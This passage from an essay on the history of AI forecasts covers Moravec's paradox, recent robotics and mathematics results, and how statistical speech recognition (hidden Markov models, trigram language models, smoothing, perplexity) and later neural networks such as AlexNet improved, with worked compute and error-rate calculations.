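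The objection about selection is sound insofar as the paradox is a claim about tasks in general, but it weakens the historical observation less. Papert scheduled the naming of cups and tools for the end of August; he did not choose it because it was known to be easy for people and hard for machines. Researchers recorded their expectations about vision before they knew how hard it would be, so later selection cannot explain why those expectations were wrong. Moravec included common sense in his 1978 list of hard tasks, but he mistakenly thought that reasoning could do without it.

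### Erdil's defence

Erdil published a reworked version of the paradox in December 2024, more than a year before Narayanan's essay. He also found Moravec's explanation inadequate. Basic communication is a very old skill, for example, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do.

A more serious problem is the size of the genome. Moravec had written that the sensory and motor parts of the brain have a billion years of experience encoded in them. Erdil estimates that the brain's connections hold around 100 terabytes, while the human genome holds less than one gigabyte. Evolution therefore cannot have written a person's skills into the genes in any detail. It could only have designed the brain's general structure and its way of learning, and each child has to learn the rest. (Moravec had himself pointed out the mismatch between genome and brain in 1998.)

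In Erdil's version, tasks are hard to automate when the brain's methods for them have evolved for a long time under strong selection. He adds that these tasks seem easy because people judge difficulty by how much performance varies from person to person, and long selection leaves little variation. Nearly everyone can walk and see, whereas the best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as typical ones.

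This leads to forecasts, unlike Moravec's original remark. Erdil expected AI to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research relatively early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later.

### Mathematics and robots in 2026

The mathematical half of that forecast has held up well. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Narayanan had called superhuman AI reasoning a myth, which is no longer tenable for mathematics. His distinction between closed and open domains is easier to defend. A proof is either valid or not, and a program can often check it, so mathematics is closer to chess than to law, where he expected progress to be slow.

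Results in robotics are mixed. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published fifteen household challenges for humanoid robots, from opening doors to hanging up a shirt. He expected the hardest to take a year to a year and a half. Within about three months, the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robots used a key, washed a greasy pan and spread peanut butter, with cameras but no sense of touch. Holson lowered his estimate of the wait for useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. This supports Narayanan's warning that the paradox gives false comfort about robots.

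The robots were still far less reliable than people. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%. Holson said that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. By March 2026, Physical Intelligence had added a memory system for tasks lasting more than ten minutes, and Holson had set harder challenges. One of them, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, is to carry the rubbish through a door, down some steps and out to the kerb. The evidence so far supports Erdil's order, with research mathematics coming before dependable housework.

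Physical Intelligence attributes the paradox to a shortage of data, a possible explanation besides evolution. People have written down a great deal of mathematics, but nobody posts detailed instructions for moving an arm to clean a pan, because everyone knows how to do it and nobody can put it into words. The company collected under nine hours of demonstrations for most of the tasks and used them to adjust a model it had already trained on many other robot tasks. When it instead adjusted a standard model for images and text, which had no robot training, the robots completed none of the tasks.

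Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) reports that speakers at a conference pointed out that humanoid robots can do backflips, which few people can, while many of these robots still struggle with stairs or a glass of water. Any version of the paradox that contrasts movement with reasoning has trouble explaining this, because all of these tasks are movements, and a backflip also demands strength and balance. A robot can do a backflip the same way every time on a flat floor, whereas stairs and glasses vary. Narayanan's contrast between closed and open tasks explains the difference better than how long ago the skills evolved.

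In 1991 Moravec expected that between 2000 and 2010 robots with a billion operations a second would climb stairs reliably and handle most objects. By the end of 2025 a single chip could perform hundreds of thousands of times as many operations a second, and many robots still had trouble with both tasks. Holson thinks that each step towards coping with new conditions takes about ten times as much data, so days of collecting demonstrations become weeks or months. Moravec's estimates count operations per second and do not include that work.

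## How statistical speech recognition turned context into probabilities, 1975 to 2005

In 1972, a group at IBM began to build speech recognisers that learned mostly from examples. Frederick Jelinek, who led the group, writes in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that IBM worried computers would soon be fast enough for everything its customers wanted, and that its business would then disappear. Somebody suggested speech recognition because it would use a great deal of computing, and a task force recommended it in 1971.

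### The formula

Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses on information theory, the mathematics of sending messages through unreliable channels. They treated speech as such a channel. The speaker has a string of words *W* in mind, the mouth and the microphone turn it into a sound *A*, and the recogniser has to find the *W* that maximises P(*W*|*A*), the probability of the words given the sound.

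Nobody can estimate that probability directly, because the same sound never occurs twice in exactly the same form. Bayes's rule turns it round:

P(*W*|*A*) = P(*A*|*W*) × P(*W*) ÷ P(*A*).

The sound is the same whichever words the program is considering, so P(*A*) makes no difference to the choice. The recogniser needs only the *W* that maximises

P(*A*|*W*) × P(*W*).

The acoustic model estimates P(*A*|*W*), the probability that someone who says the words *W* will produce the sound *A*. The language model estimates P(*W*), the probability that someone would say those words.

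Suppose a speaker says "he threw the ball" but slurs the last word, so the sound fits "bowl" slightly better. In this invented example, the acoustic model gives the sound a probability of 0.0004 if the word was "ball" and 0.0006 if it was "bowl". After "threw the", the language model gives "ball" a probability of 0.1 and "bowl" 0.002.

- ball: 0.0004 × 0.1 = 0.00004
- bowl: 0.0006 × 0.002 = 0.0000012

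"Ball" scores 33 times as high as "bowl." If the speaker really did throw a bowl, the program would get the word wrong unless the sound fit "bowl" more than 50 times better than "ball." In 1951, Miller had described human listeners weighing sound against context in the same way and making the same mistakes.

Pierce had said in 1969 that a machine would need something like a native speaker's intelligence to make such guesses. But the formula requires only a number for each string of words, and that number can come from counting as well as from understanding. Transcription is also easier than translation in one respect, because a recogniser that hears "The box was in the pen" has to write "pen" but does not have to know which kind of pen is meant.

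### Hidden Markov models

IBM estimated P(*A*|*W*) with hidden Markov models, as Baker had in Dragon. A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to every other. In a hidden Markov model, each state can also produce any of a range of outputs, each with its own probability. The states are "hidden" because someone who sees only the outputs cannot tell for certain which states produced them.

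Makhoul and Schwartz (1994), in *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, explain how this works for speech:

1. Every hundredth of a second, the program measures the spectrum of the sound and replaces it with the closest of 256 stored spectra. A second of speech becomes a string of 100 code numbers.
2. Each speech sound has a model with three states, which correspond roughly to its beginning, middle and end. Each state has a probability for each of the 256 codes.
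3. At each step, the model either stays in the same state or moves forward. Staying allows for slow speech, and skipping the middle state allows for very short sounds.
4. The program multiplies the probabilities along a path through the states. The result is the probability that this sound, by this path, produced these codes.

Take three codes and a path that spends one step in each state. If the states give the codes probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and the two moves between states have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the path scores

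0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.0018.

If the model for another sound gives the same codes 0.00015, the evidence favours the original sound by 12 to 1.

A word is a chain of these models and a sentence is a chain of words, so the whole recogniser is one large network that a program can search the way Dragon and Harpy searched theirs.

The more important difference from Harpy was that a hidden Markov model's probabilities are calculated from recorded speech, whereas Carnegie Mellon's researchers had written many of Harpy's rules by hand. The procedure, called the Baum-Welch algorithm, needs only recordings, their transcripts, and a pronunciation dictionary. Nobody has to mark where one sound ends and the next begins. The program starts with rough probabilities, uses them to line up the text with the recording, recalculates the probabilities from the result, and repeats. About five passes are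 usually enough. Makhoul and Schwartz note that this takes a lot of computing but not much human labour. The early forecasts had allowed for a lot of human labour but not much computing.

### Sounds and their neighbours

Neighbouring sounds alter a phoneme, as Fry had found with the early digit machines. The two vowels in "grey whales", for example, are the same phoneme but look different on a spectrogram, because the first comes between an "r" and a "w" and the second between a "w" and an "l". Researchers therefore built a separate statistical model, called a triphone, for each phoneme between each pair of neighbours. According to Makhoul and Schwartz, this roughly halved the word error rate. Allowing for neighbours across the boundary between two words cut it by about another 20%.

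This is the nearest layer of context, and it is expensive. With 40 speech sounds, there are

40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000

possible triphones. Each has three states with 256 probabilities, which makes about 49 million numbers to estimate. Without triphones there would be about 31,000. An hour of speech contains only 360,000 of the hundredth-of-a-second measurements, far too few for 49 million probabilities.

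IBM used 50 basic sounds, which gave 125,000 possible triphones, a number Jelinek calls "intolerable". The problem was manageable because only a few thousand triphones turn up in practice, and a program can pool those that behave alike. Jelinek's group had a program sort neighbouring sounds into classes with similar effects.

### Eight trillion word sequences

IBM's first recogniser handled sentences from an artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol". The group could calculate P(*W*) exactly because it had written the grammar. In about 1978 it moved to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, so it had to estimate how likely people were to write any given sentence. Stan Petrick, a linguist on loan to the group, had told his colleagues, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar," but he never made one.

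The group predicted each word from the two before it, as the computer designer John Cocke had suggested. This is called a trigram model. A model that uses only the previous word is a bigram model, and the general term is n-gram model. To estimate the chance of "window" after "out the", the program counts how often "out the window" occurs in a large body of text and divides by the count for "out the".

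The trouble is the number of possible sequences. The group called its recogniser Tangora, after a champion typist, and later gave it a vocabulary of 20,000 words. That allows

20,000 × 20,000 × 20,000 = 8 trillion

sequences of three words. Brown, deSouza and colleagues (1992), in *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, looked at how many such sequences people actually use. They took 366 million words of English, with about 260,000 different words among them.

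| | Possible | Found in the text | Found only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-word sequences | 68 billion | 14 million | 8 million |
| Three-word sequences | 18 quadrillion | 75 million | 54 million |

The storage problem was much smaller than Miller's 250 billion possible pairs had suggested, because a program has to store only the pairs that occur. In this text, about one in every 4,700 possible pairs occurred.

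Learning was harder. A formula of Alan Turing's estimates how often new text will contain something that the old text did not. It divides the number of sequences seen exactly once by the total number of words, which here gives

54 million ÷ 366 million ≈ 14.7%.

A ten-word sentence contains eight three-word sequences. If each has a 14.7% chance of being new, and the chances are independent, 72% of such sentences will contain at least one new sequence. Simple counting would give that sequence, and therefore the whole sentence, a probability of zero, however clearly the speaker had said it.

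### Smoothing

The remedy is smoothing, which takes a little probability from the sequences in the text and gives it to those that are missing. IBM at first did this by mixing the three-word, two-word and one-word counts:

P(*w*₃|*w*₁,*w*₂) = λ₃ *f*(*w*₃|*w*₁,*w*₂) + λ₂ *f*(*w*₃|*w*₂) + λ₁ *f*(*w*₃).

Each *f* is a frequency counted in the text, and the three weights λ add up to 1.

Imagine a text of a million words in which "in the" occurs often but "in the playpen" never does. "The" occurs 50,000 times and "the playpen" 10 times, a frequency of 0.0002. "Playpen" occurs 15 times altogether, a frequency of 0.000015. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability of "playpen" after "in the" is

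0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.000015 = 0.0000615.

That is small, but a clear recording can now overcome it. The program chooses the weights by testing them on text it did not use for the counts. Brown and colleagues set aside 4.6 million words for this and let the weights depend on how common the previous two words were, because three-word counts are reliable only when they are based on many examples.

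### Perplexity

IBM also needed to measure how much a language model helped. The teams in ARPA's speech program had used the average branching factor, which can be misleading. A grammar that offers 81 words at one point and only one word at each of the next three has an average branching factor of (81 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 21, but it allows only 81 sentences. A grammar with three options at each of the four points also allows 81 sentences, but its average branching factor is 3.

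Jelinek's group replaced this average with perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. For four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4, as if the recogniser had four equally likely words to choose from each time. Both of the grammars above have a perplexity of 3 if all their sentences are equally likely.

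The trigram model of Brown and colleagues had a perplexity of 244 on a varied collection of English outside its training data. If all 260,000 words in its vocabulary had been equally likely, the perplexity would have been 260,000. The model therefore reduced the effective number of choices for each word about a thousandfold by using the two preceding words, without anything that anyone would call understanding.

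### From linguists' rules to data

Many linguists and artificial intelligence researchers disliked this approach. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, recall that linguists knew no Markov process could generate a natural language correctly. Grammar can connect words that are any distance apart. In "The ships that left port on Tuesday are late", the choice between "is" and "are" depends on "ships", but a trigram model predicts the verb from only the two words before it, "on Tuesday". Artificial intelligence researchers doubted that anything so simple could replace the knowledge of grammar and meaning that Newell's group had called for in 1971.

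The linguists were right about language, but Huang and colleagues answer that the engineers needed only an approximation good enough to choose between candidates and were not proposing a theory of language. The engineers could always add states to the model if some piece of the history proved useful. They could find out whether the approximation was good enough only by measuring errors.

Jelinek writes that his group at IBM thought trigrams crude and was "sure" that a grammatical model would be better. In 1987 it paid the University of Lancaster to mark up the structure of a large number of English sentences, and asked for quantity even if some quality was lost. Local housewives did the work, because the group believed that the mistakes of intelligent native speakers would cancel out. But using the parts of speech of the preceding words to predict the next one did not improve recognition.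 Some other refinements helped, though not enough to justify the extra complication once very large amounts of text were available.

In 1987 the group began applying the same formula to translation, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. An anonymous reviewer rejected its paper in March 1988 with the comment that "the crude force of computers is not science". That view of science is arguable, but statistical methods soon took over both speech recognition and translation. Kenneth Church's *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2007) describes the change as a swing from rationalism in the 1970s to empiricism in the 1990s, and lists IBM's speech group among the empiricists.

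In speech recognition, the change came through shared tests. ARPA began a new program in 1984, and its contractors all trained and tested their systems on the same recordings every six to nine months. Hidden Markov models soon did better than the alternatives. Makhoul and Schwartz report that word error rates in the program fell by a factor of five in five years. They credit better models of sound and language, the common recordings, and faster computers and search methods, which let a researcher run a large experiment overnight and revise the system the next morning. Their account is some of the best evidence for Moravec's 1978 complaint that slow machines kept him from trying ideas, although speech researchers by then also had a method that could use the extra speed.

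### Sphinx with and without its grammar

IBM had given up the artificial grammar but kept other restrictions. Users of its Tangora system had to pause between words, speak into a close microphone and record samples of their speech to train it. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, by contrast, recognised continuous speech from speakers who were not in its training data, but only for queries to a naval database, with a vocabulary of 997 words.

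Raj Reddy used Sphinx to show how much knowledge of language reduced recognition errors. In his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published as *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (1988), he reported that the system got 4% of words wrong with all its knowledge, 6% without the word frequencies, and 30% without any syntax. *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and Reddy, 1990) gives the corresponding perplexities.

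| What Sphinx had to go on | Perplexity | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 997 | 29% |
| A list of which words may follow which | 60 | 6% |
| The same list with frequencies | 20 | 4% |

The error rate without syntax is, if anything, too low. Sphinx cannot distinguish words that sound the same without a grammar, so the scorers counted confusions between them as correct in that test.

Most of the benefit came from a very simple kind of context. The list of allowed pairs covers only neighbouring words and contains nothing about ships or what a naval officer might want to know. Makhoul and Schwartz offer a rule of thumb that fits Sphinx well: other things being equal, errors grow with the square root of perplexity. Raising perplexity from 20 to 997 should multiply errors by the square root of 50, or about 7, which would take a 4% error rate to 28%.

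Better models of sounds also reduced errors. *The SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and colleagues, 1989) describes an improved version with such models, which included the effect of one word on the next. Its error rate was 18% without a grammar and 4% with the list of allowed word pairs. Both rates had fallen by about a third, although the system had no new knowledge of which words follow which.

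Variety among speakers also measurably increased errors. By another of Makhoul and Schwartz's rules of thumb, a recogniser trained on many people makes about four times as many errors with a new speaker as one trained on that speaker alone, if both have the same amount of training speech. It needs about 15 times as much training speech to do equally well. This is consistent with results on the naval queries, where errors fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of training speech, since the square root of 15 is close to four. But the test sentences there followed the same patterns as the training sentences. When researchers doubled the training speech for sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, errors hardly fell.

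### Reddy on search and knowledge

In the same address, Reddy explained why perception takes so much more computing than puzzles do. A perceiving machine needs more knowledge, has to handle data at a much higher rate, and must respond immediately. A puzzle may take a few dozen symbols to describe, and the program can solve it slowly. A microphone delivers perhaps 10,000 measurements a second, and a speech recognizer must keep up with them to be useful in a conversation. Unlike Moravec's appeal to evolution, Reddy's explanation relies on things that an engineer can measure, all of which the early forecasts had left out.

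Reddy also set out the principle that search and knowledge can replace each other. A program can make up for having little knowledge by trying more possibilities, or use extensive knowledge to skip most of them, as Harpy did.

Sphinx's results show that more search cannot by itself replace knowledge in speech recognition. More search helps a program solve a puzzle because the program can check whether it has found the solution. A speech recogniser can only compare the scores of possible sentences. Without syntax, some wrong sentence often scores higher than the right one, and a more thorough search then finds the wrong sentence more reliably. Computing could replace the missing knowledge only indirectly, when researchers used it to extract word frequencies and sound patterns from data.

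Sphinx also shows that the first program to perform a task can be a poor guide to how much computing the task needs. Reddy reported that the system had become 75 times faster. Such a gain can come from both faster machines and a better program, but only a better program reduces the amount of calculation. If faster machines had supplied a factor of five, for instance, the improved program would need a fifteenth of the original calculation. At the rate of progress Moravec measured in 1976, tenfold every five years, a 75-fold improvement in hardware alone would take more than nine years. A forecaster who timed the first version and assumed that only the hardware would improve could have been too pessimistic by most of a decade.

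### Dictation before 2000

Reddy's record as a forecaster was mixed. In 1976 he predicted that a $20,000 system for recognizing connected speech would be possible within ten years. Huang and colleagues, including Reddy himself, admit that it took longer. In 1988 he correctly predicted that large-vocabulary dictation would arrive before 2000.

James Baker, who had built Dragon, worked at IBM before founding Dragon Systems with his wife Janet. The company spent 15 years developing NaturallySpeaking, which went on sale in 1997. IBM released a competitor, ViaVoice, the same year. Users could speak without pausing, and by the late 1990s the vocabularies were so large that people no longer noticed missing rare words. The software also learned new names as the user corrected it.

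Both products ran on ordinary desktop computers. According to Huang and colleagues, Dragon had aimed from the start to make each version the best recogniser that could keep up with a speaker on the desktop machines of the day. The company preferred simplified algorithms that balanced computation and accuracy well to new ones with fewer errors. A desktop computer of the late 1990s executed a few hundred million instructions a second. That is about what Newell's group had allowed in 1971 for 1,000 words and an artificial grammar, though instructions on different machines are not strictly comparable. A PDP-10 of 1976 would have needed several minutes for each second of dictation, so slow computers were an obstacle. But even a 1976 machine as fast as a 1997 desktop could not have taken dictation, because nobody had the hundreds of millions of words of text, the recordings or the trained models.

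Reddy's forecast succeeded partly because dictation is a narrower task than it sounds. One cooperative person speaks deliberately, and the program can adjust to that person. Lippmann wrote in 1997 that recognisers could not work in normal surroundings without a close or directional microphone, or a push-to-talk switch. Licklider had expected a recogniser with a 2,000-word vocabulary by 1965 under roughly these conditions. Unlike Licklider, Reddy had a working system with measured error rates when he made his forecast, and the kind of improvements he needed was already under way.

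### The gap to human listeners

Machines were still far behind people at recognizing speech, as Lippmann showed in the year NaturallySpeaking appeared. He compared the best published results for machines with tests of human listeners on the same or similar material.

| Material | People, words wrong | Machines, words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Naval queries, with grammar | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 1,000-word vocabulary, no useful grammar | 2% | 17% |
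| Business news, good close microphone | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| Business news, cheap microphone | 0.8% | 24% |
| *Wall Street Journal* sentences in car noise | 1% | 12.8% |
| Telephone conversations | 4% | 43% |

The human tests are not perfectly matched. For example, only one person took the test on naval queries, while the figures for business news come from the majority vote of three listeners. But most of the differences are too large for this to matter much.

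Lippmann's results for strings of digits suggested that missing context was not the main cause, and these figures support that. In the test without a useful grammar, people heard nonsense such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", and the machine had to treat all 1,000 words as equally likely. The machine still made more than eight times as many errors as people did. The microphone results also support this, because business news has the same grammar and subject matter whatever the microphone. A cheap microphone more than tripled the machine's errors, while people still got fewer than one word in a hundred wrong.

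Lippmann also describes an experiment that roughly separates the causes of the gap. A program searched telephone conversations about credit cards for 20 keywords, such as "card" and "charge", and missed 31.1% of their occurrences on average at a fixed range of false alarm rates. Two people then listened to the clips it had selected and rejected those that did not contain the keyword. When they heard little more than the word itself, the miss rate fell to 12.8%. With two more seconds of conversation on either side, it fell to 7.4%, almost the lowest figure the test allowed. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from hearing the sounds better, and a quarter from context.

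A rougher calculation for whole conversations gives a similar answer. Lippmann reports that when people guess the next word of a sentence, their perplexity is at least three times lower than a trigram model's. By the square-root rule, cutting a machine's perplexity by a factor of three would cut its errors by a factor of about 1.7. Its error rate on telephone conversations would fall from 43% to about 25%, which is still six times the human rate. The rule comes from easier material and may not hold for conversations, but it would have to be badly wrong for context to explain most of the difference between machines and people.

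The way people talk accounts for part of the rest. In one test, people held conversations and later read transcripts of them aloud. The recogniser got 52.6% of words wrong in the conversations and 28.8% when the same words were read aloud. People also adapt quickly to a new voice. In a Japanese experiment, listeners in noise got 30% of syllables wrong when the speaker changed with every syllable and 24% when the speaker stayed the same. Hearing three syllables from a new speaker was enough to remove the difference.

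Speech researchers spent the next decade on these problems, but in 2005 the best recognisers still combined hidden Markov models with n-grams, trained on much more speech and text than before. When Jelinek accepted a lifetime achievement award in 2009, he said that the field was still "very far" from solving speech recognition or translation. He thought this was good because new students would not have to change fields mid-career.

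## What data, graphics processors and neural networks solved, 2009 to 2022

In 2012, neural networks made about a third fewer errors than older methods in transcribing telephone conversations, and about two-fifths fewer in naming objects in photographs. A neural network is a program built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total on. Neural networks were decades old, but by 2012 researchers had far more labelled examples to train them on and much faster processors.

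### How a network learns its own features

Papert's 1966 plan required someone to describe what a cup looks like. Convolutional networks, which came to dominate computer vision, learn this from labelled pictures.

1. A filter is a small grid of weights. The network places it over a patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel's brightness by the weight on top of it, and adds the results. With weights of −1, 0 and 1, three pixels of brightness 10, 10 and 90 give −10 + 0 + 90 = 80, while three equally bright pixels give 0. This filter responds to vertical edges.
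2. The network moves the same filter across the whole picture and records how strongly each place responds.
3. Filters in the next layer read these records instead of the pixels, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Later layers respond to larger patterns, such as a wheel or an eye.
4. The last layer gives each category a score.

The weights start as random numbers. During training, the program compares the network's scores for a picture with the correct label. Then, in a procedure called backpropagation, it works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many pictures, some of the filters have become edge detectors much like those the MIT group wrote by hand, because edges help to tell objects apart.

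Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories used such a network in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. They trained it on 7,291 pictures of 16 by 16 pixels. The network had only 9,760 weights and misread 5% of new digits.

Using the same filter across the whole image greatly reduces the number of weights to learn. The first layer of AlexNet, the network that made the method famous, has 96 filters with 363 weights each, or about 35,000 weights. The layer applies each filter at 3,025 places, so with separate weights for every place it would have had 105 million. Sharing the weights reduces the number of examples needed to train the network, but not the computing, because the layer still has to do 105 million multiplications for each image.

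### AlexNet

In 2009, Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web. They had paid people online to sort the photographs into categories. A yearly contest using 1,000 of the categories began in 2010. Each entry could make five guesses per picture, and a top-5 error was counted only if all five were wrong.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. It had five convolutional layers, three further layers and 60 million weights. According to *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019), training it on 1.2 million pictures took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics processors. A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip designed to compute many pixels of a video game at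 once. It suits neural networks because most of the multiplications in a layer do not depend on one another, so the chip can do many of them at once.

The winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on features its designers had chosen. The winner averaged the answers of seven networks, two of which had first trained on about 15 million ImageNet pictures. A single network had an error of 18.2%, so most of the lead came from the basic method, but reaching 15.3% took several times as much computing as training one network.

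Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Other researchers got better results sooner by also changing the networks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the winning error rates in the ImageNet competition as 28.2% in 2010 and 3.57% in 2015.

*ZynqNet* (2020) puts the human error rate at about 5%, "with explicit training and concentrated effort". That figure comes mainly from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a student of Li's, who practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 pictures. More than a hundred of the categories are breeds of dog, so a person can see an animal clearly and still choose the wrong category. Beating Karpathy did not mean that a machine could see as well as a person, and networks that did well on ImageNet often failed on other kinds of pictures. The contest is now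 over. Since 2021, the best programs have put more than 90% of the pictures in the right category at the first guess, and many of the remaining errors involve wrong or debatable labels.

### AlexNet on older computers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put the training compute of AlexNet at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. A rough check gives a similar figure. *ZynqNet* reports that AlexNet needs about 1.1 billion multiplications and as many additions to process one picture, or 2.2 billion FLOP. Working backwards to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, and the training went through the 1.2 million pictures about 90 times:

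2.2 billion × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 7 × 10^17 FLOP.

This is somewhat high, partly because Krizhevsky divided some layers between the two processors and left out the connections between the halves.

The first model of the PDP-10, the KA10, took about 3 microseconds per instruction, according to Computer History Wiki's *KA10*, or about 333,000 instructions a second. Suppose, generously, that each instruction performs one FLOP. Training AlexNet would then have taken

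4.7 × 10^17 ÷ 333,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^12 seconds,

or 45,000 years. The later KL10, which Digital (1997), the manufacturer, describes as four times faster, would have needed 11,000 years.

For a workstation, LeCun's digit network provides a measured speed. Karpathy (2022) rebuilt the network and counted 64,000 multiplications per picture and 167,693 presentations of a picture during training. The original run took three days on a Sun workstation, so the speed was

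64,000 × 2 × 3 × 167,693 ÷ 259,200 seconds ≈ 250,000 FLOP/s.

LeCun's group used a general-purpose simulator, which probably wasted much of the machine's computing power. Well-written numerical code could reach roughly 10 million FLOP/s on a good workstation from around 1990.

| Computer | FLOP/s | Time to train AlexNet once |
|---|---|---|
| PDP-10 (KA10), 1967 | 333,000 | 45,000 years |
| PDP-10 (KL10), 1975 | 1.3 million | 11,000 years |
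| Sun workstation with LeCun's software, 1989 | 250,000 | 60,000 years |
| Good workstation, about 1990 | 10 million | 1,500 years |
| Two graphics processors, 2012 | 1 trillion | 5 to 6 days |

At a million operations a second, a PDP-10 running the trained AlexNet would need 2,200 seconds, or 37 minutes, to name the object in one photograph. McCarthy had argued in 1976 that anyone who knew how to solve vision could demonstrate it on a PDP-10, given 44 hours per picture. AlexNet supports his argument on speed but not on memory. The PDP-10's KA10 processor could address 262,144 words, and AlexNet has about 230 times as many weights, so the program would have had to fetch them from disk or tape in pieces.

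Moravec's estimate, which he based on the thickness of the visual cortex, is also fairly close to what AlexNet used. He had allowed a thousand operations, each taking 160 instructions per pixel, for a total of 160,000 instructions per pixel. AlexNet used about 44,000 FLOP per pixel on images of about 50,000 pixels, which is within a factor of four of his estimate. However, AlexNet only labels objects, while the cortex also judges distance and movement.

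These machines could not supply the computing needed to train AlexNet. Training went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times, and processing a picture in training took three times as much computing as using the network to name the objects in it. The total was equivalent to naming the objects in 324 million pictures.

### Neural networks in speech recognition

Geoffrey Hinton and ten colleagues at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM pooled their groups' results in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012). The groups kept the hidden Markov models and the search, and used a deep neural network only to estimate how well a slice of sound fits each state.

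The older recognisers described each state with a mixture of bell curves, fitted mostly to that state's sounds. The neural network instead took in about a tenth of a second of sound and gave a probability for every state at once. All the states shared the network's inner layers, so each recording helped train the features for all of them.

The network estimates the probability of a state given the sound, but a hidden Markov model uses the probability of the sound given the state. By Bayes's rule, dividing the network's estimate by how common the state is gives a score proportional to the probability the model uses. If the network gives one state a probability of 0.02 and another 0.03, and they make up 0.1% and 1% of all speech, the scores are 0.02 ÷ 0.001 = 20 and 0.03 ÷ 0.01 = 3. The sound is therefore much better evidence for the rarer state.

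| Material | Hours of training speech | Older method, errors | Neural network, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Voice searches (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |

On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, the older method reached a word error rate of 18.6% with about 2,000 hours of training speech. The neural network did as well with 309 hours, less than a sixth as much. The gains on broadcast news and YouTube were far smaller, so a forecaster who had seen only the telephone results would have overestimated them.

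The Switchboard result also showed that a third of the older recogniser's errors could be removed without adding context. The network had no more information about English or the subject of the conversation than the older recogniser did, but it identified the sounds better. Lippmann's comparison with human listeners had suggested that this would reduce errors.

The computing was well beyond the machines of the early 1990s. The Switchboard network had seven inner layers and about 45 million weights. At 100 slices a second, 309 hours of speech contain 111 million slices, and training takes about six FLOP per weight for each slice:

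45 million × 6 × 111 million ≈ 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

At 10 million FLOP/s, a single pass through the recordings would have taken 95 years. On the KL10 it would have taken about 700.

### Human parity on the telephone

In October 2016, Wayne Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that their system transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professionals. To measure the human error rate, they added the test recordings to the ordinary work of a transcription service without telling the transcribers that they were being tested. One person typed each recording from scratch, and a second listened and corrected the text. The researchers scored these transcripts with the same rules they used for the system's.

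George Saon and colleagues at IBM measured the human error rate again in 2017, in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Three transcribers worked independently, a fourth person checked their transcripts, and IBM reported the best of the three results. The recordings came from Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, in which people talk to family and friends.

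| | Switchboard, words wrong | CallHome, words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| IBM's transcribers, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Both studies used the same CallHome recordings, but their human error rates differed by a factor of 1.7. Microsoft's figure comes from transcribers doing their normal work, and IBM's from people taking considerable care. By IBM's figure, the machine still made 50% more errors than people did on these conversations between relatives and friends. Switchboard was also easier for the machines because most of the speakers in its test appear in its training recordings too.

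In August 2017, Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, equal to the rate IBM had reported for humans. Microsoft's system predicted each word partly from what both speakers had said earlier in the conversation, which trigram models had ignored. The claim of parity with humans was fair for Switchboard but did not extend to conversation in general. Still, machines had improved greatly in the twenty years since Lippmann reported an error rate of 43% on telephone conversations. By 2021 the best systems were below 5% on Switchboard, and researchers have largely moved on to harder recordings.

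### Moore's forecast of the hours needed

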